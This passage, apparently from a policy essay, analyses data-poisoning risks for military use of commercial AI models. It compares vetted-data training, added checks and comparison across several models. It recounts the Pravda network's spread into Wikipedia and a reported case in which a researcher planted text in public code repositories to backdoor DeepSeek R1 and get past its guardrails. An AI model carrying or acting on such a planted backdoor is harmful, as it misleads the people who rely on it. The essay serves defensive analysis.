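Khlaaf and West's later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues that ordinary military safety procedures would easily have exposed these risks in the Pentagon's pilot projects, and that AI companies' tests of their models' capabilities are no substitute for those procedures. Khlaaf has since said, in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon's four contracts for frontier models had allowed, and pointed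 out that the Pentagon had halved its operational testing office. The contracts also had the companies forecast the risks of their own future products, according to The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*. Khlaaf called the reasoning behind this dubious.

### The case for commercial models

Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) reports that AI companies tell the military their work training models on vast amounts of data could give it new capabilities. The US government now largely accepts this argument and adapts commercial models for defence use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the Iran campaign showed that AI is central to American warfighting. Central Command used Claude in that campaign, through Maven.

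Replacing a model is slow even when another company has one ready. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. A government-built replacement would take longer because it would need training first. It would then need the same security authorisation as any other system, a process that CSET's *Outpaced* (2026) calls a major barrier to getting secure systems to the armed forces quickly.

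Some supporters of fast adoption take poisoning seriously. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood say in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, that fear of poisoning is slowing adoption. They report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has named "model poisoning" and "insider threats" at AI companies as concerns. They propose making security standards a condition of Pentagon contracts, covering data filtering, staff, hardware and model audits. According to Toh and Mullins, Michael's complaint about Anthropic was that the military can't leave its rules and policies in one company's hands. That is a reason to have several suppliers, but not to give up commercial models.

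This case rests on capability and speed, so it could be right even if Khlaaf and colleagues are right about traceability. The two sides would then disagree about how much unverifiable risk is acceptable in exchange for speed, and the answer may differ between a tool that drafts reports and one that ranks targets.

### Positions in between

In an Israeli memorandum, Hershkovitz advises decision makers to assume that some poisoning will succeed. The memorandum recommends layered defences: checking data, making training less sensitive to any one item, testing the finished model, and planning for repair. The most reliable repair is full retraining on verified clean data. Hershkovitz also wants exercises that show how analysts behave when a model's output is plausible but unreliable. Too much suspicion is also a risk, because commanders who lose confidence in their tools may abandon them and lose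 the advantage in speed to the adversary.

In *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Mark Ginsberg would not trust a model where accuracy matters unless someone can verify what its developer trained it on. The article presents this as a standard for data provenance, but applying it strictly would exclude all the leading commercial models and so come close to keeping military systems apart from commercial ones.

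In their Lawfare article, Sam Bresnick and Probasco argue that as militaries rely more on AI to analyse large datasets, corrupting data becomes a military strategy, which could also affect civilian data.

### Incidents and scenarios

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from experiments or imagined attacks, but two of the four civilian cases in Hershkovitz's memorandum are real events: the corruption of Tay and the Pravda network's spread into Wikipedia. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz also writes that the network "successfully poisons AI training data". The best support for this is DFRLab's audit, which Ginsberg cites in Breaking Defense. DFRLab found Pravda pages in Common Crawl and got a major open-weight model to recite Russian propaganda almost word for word. But the recited article came from RT,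 so the audit is evidence that the model learned Russian state text, not that it learned from the Pravda network.

The other two cases are research. One is Carlini and colleagues' dataset study, and the other is an experiment in which a team altered the data behind a simple model for warfarin doses. This changed the doses for three quarters of patients by an average of 93%, but no patient received the altered doses.

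Hershkovitz's military examples are hypothetical scenarios, such as a model that overlooks enemy forces, mistakes friendly ones for hostile, or sends supplies to the wrong place. Hershkovitz also describes a real experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made image models misread it, but the researchers changed the sign, not the training data. The hypothetical scenarios draw partly on the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on a West Point website that urges the United States to secretly poison its adversaries' AI data.

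Bresnick and Probasco open with real systems, including Maven, but these examples show that militaries rely on AI, not that their data has been corrupted. Ginsberg says that adversaries are already poisoning the models analysts use, but also says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American think tank IAPS, is more careful. It lists data poisoning among failures that researchers have observed in experiments and that "could plausibly" affect military operations.

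Citing a 2026 report by Banerjee and Aarne, Crovitz and colleagues say that a lone researcher planted text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek collected it to train its R1 model, and that the researcher later used the resulting backdoor to get past R1's guardrails. If the account is correct, this would be an important case of web poisoning because it affected a near-frontier commercial model outside a laboratory. But prompts that defeat guardrails often work on models nobody has poisoned. Showing that the planted text was the cause would require comparing R1 with a version that had never seen it, or at least showing that the same input failed on other models, and the brief reports neither test.

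### A model trained only on vetted text

Separation removes the web route only if the new model is trained from scratch. If a ministry fine-tunes a commercial or open-weight model on its own files, on its own servers, the resulting model still has whatever the original learned from the web.

Nobody could read all the text that a large model needs. Ten trillion tokens of English is about 7.5 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, gets through 30 million words a year:

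7,500,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000,000 = 250,000 years of one person's work

Reading even the 140 billion tokens used to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment would take 3,500 years of work, and a reader could still miss a well-written falsehood.

A ministry would therefore have to vet sources instead of documents, and accept official records, licensed books, journals and established newspapers. This would keep out strangers' comments and newly registered propaganda sites, but it would probably let in the harbour authority's page with the wrong channel depth, because the page is on an official site.

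Vetting can also bias the data. Ginsberg points out that Israel restricts reporters' access to Gaza, that Gulf states control reporting on Iranian missile strikes, and that the US government has pressed satellite companies to publish less. A collection limited to sources that a Western defence ministry trusts could have all these gaps. It might also contain too little foreign propaganda for the model to learn to recognise it, which would be a serious fault in an intelligence tool.

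Separation would not deal with threats from inside either. Crovitz and colleagues find five weaknesses at AI companies, and vetted data would address only one of them, poor filtering. A government project would have its own versions of the other four: disloyal staff, hacking, insecure data centres and unreliable model audits.

No government appears to have published an account of a large military language model trained from scratch on vetted text alone, so there is no public figure for what one would cost or how much less capable it would be. The closest public information is a March 2026 announcement, mentioned by Ginsberg, that the Pentagon would explore training on classified data. If that means adding classified material to an existing commercial model, the model would still have been trained on web text.

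A more modest version of the proposal looks feasible. Khlaaf and colleagues say that models built for one narrow military purpose do better at that task than general ones. A navy could train a small model only on its own records, without web data, to sort maintenance reports, though this model couldn't replace a general assistant.

### A commercial model with extra checks

Keeping the commercial model and adding filter tests, comparisons across languages and backdoor scans is much cheaper than building a separate military model, because these checks require no new pretraining. They reduce the risk from web poisoning but do not remove it.

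The checks also depend on access, and the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* (2026) questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to examine proprietary systems properly. The report also notes that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems. Checks written into a contract would give little protection if there were too few people to carry them out.

The United States has come part of the way with Section 1513, which has yet to produce a published contract rule.

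### Several models compared with one another

A ministry could also put the same question to models from different companies and investigate when they disagree. If poisoning affected each company separately, this would work well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three models has a 5% chance of carrying the same planted falsehood. The chance that at least two of them carry it, and so outvote the third, is

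3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Suppose half of that 5% comes from pages that all three companies collected, so the models make those errors together. The chance of a wrong majority rises to about 2.7%. If all of it comes from shared pages, the chance is 5%, and the extra models do nothing to lower it. For example, if all three models learned the harbour depth from the same page, they would all answer 14 metres.

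The evidence on slants suggests that shared errors are common. All nine of the newer models that Waight and colleagues tested gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, so an analyst who asked several of them in Chinese could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation. Different companies may also rely on the same software and model files from public repositories. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes this dependence.

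Hershkovitz discusses a stricter form of comparison, in which one developer trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their outputs by vote. If the parts don't overlap, a planted document can reach only one model. This takes more computing, and some poisoned data can affect several kinds of model at once. A buyer of finished models can't arrange this because they don't control what data each company collected.

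Comparing models' answers is probably more useful against backdoors than slants, since models from different companies are less likely to react to the same trigger in the same way. It works best when the answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or proposed commands. Even two unpoisoned models will summarise a long document differently, so a missing warning might not stand out. Running three models also takes roughly three times as much computing as running one, and somebody has to look into the disagreements.

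Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that "algorithmic monoculture" erodes the variety of thinking that lets people recognise what shared models cannot. For an important assessment, a ministry could have one analyst work from the original sources without a model, then compare that analyst's conclusions with the models' answers.

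The Pentagon already offers its staff several companies' models, but there is no public sign that it systematically compares their answers to look for poisoning. Having several suppliers may help more after a problem is found. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes designing military systems so that the state can replace their models. If tests showed that one model was poisoned, the ministry could then switch to another, provided it had first checked that the replacement didn't have the same fault.
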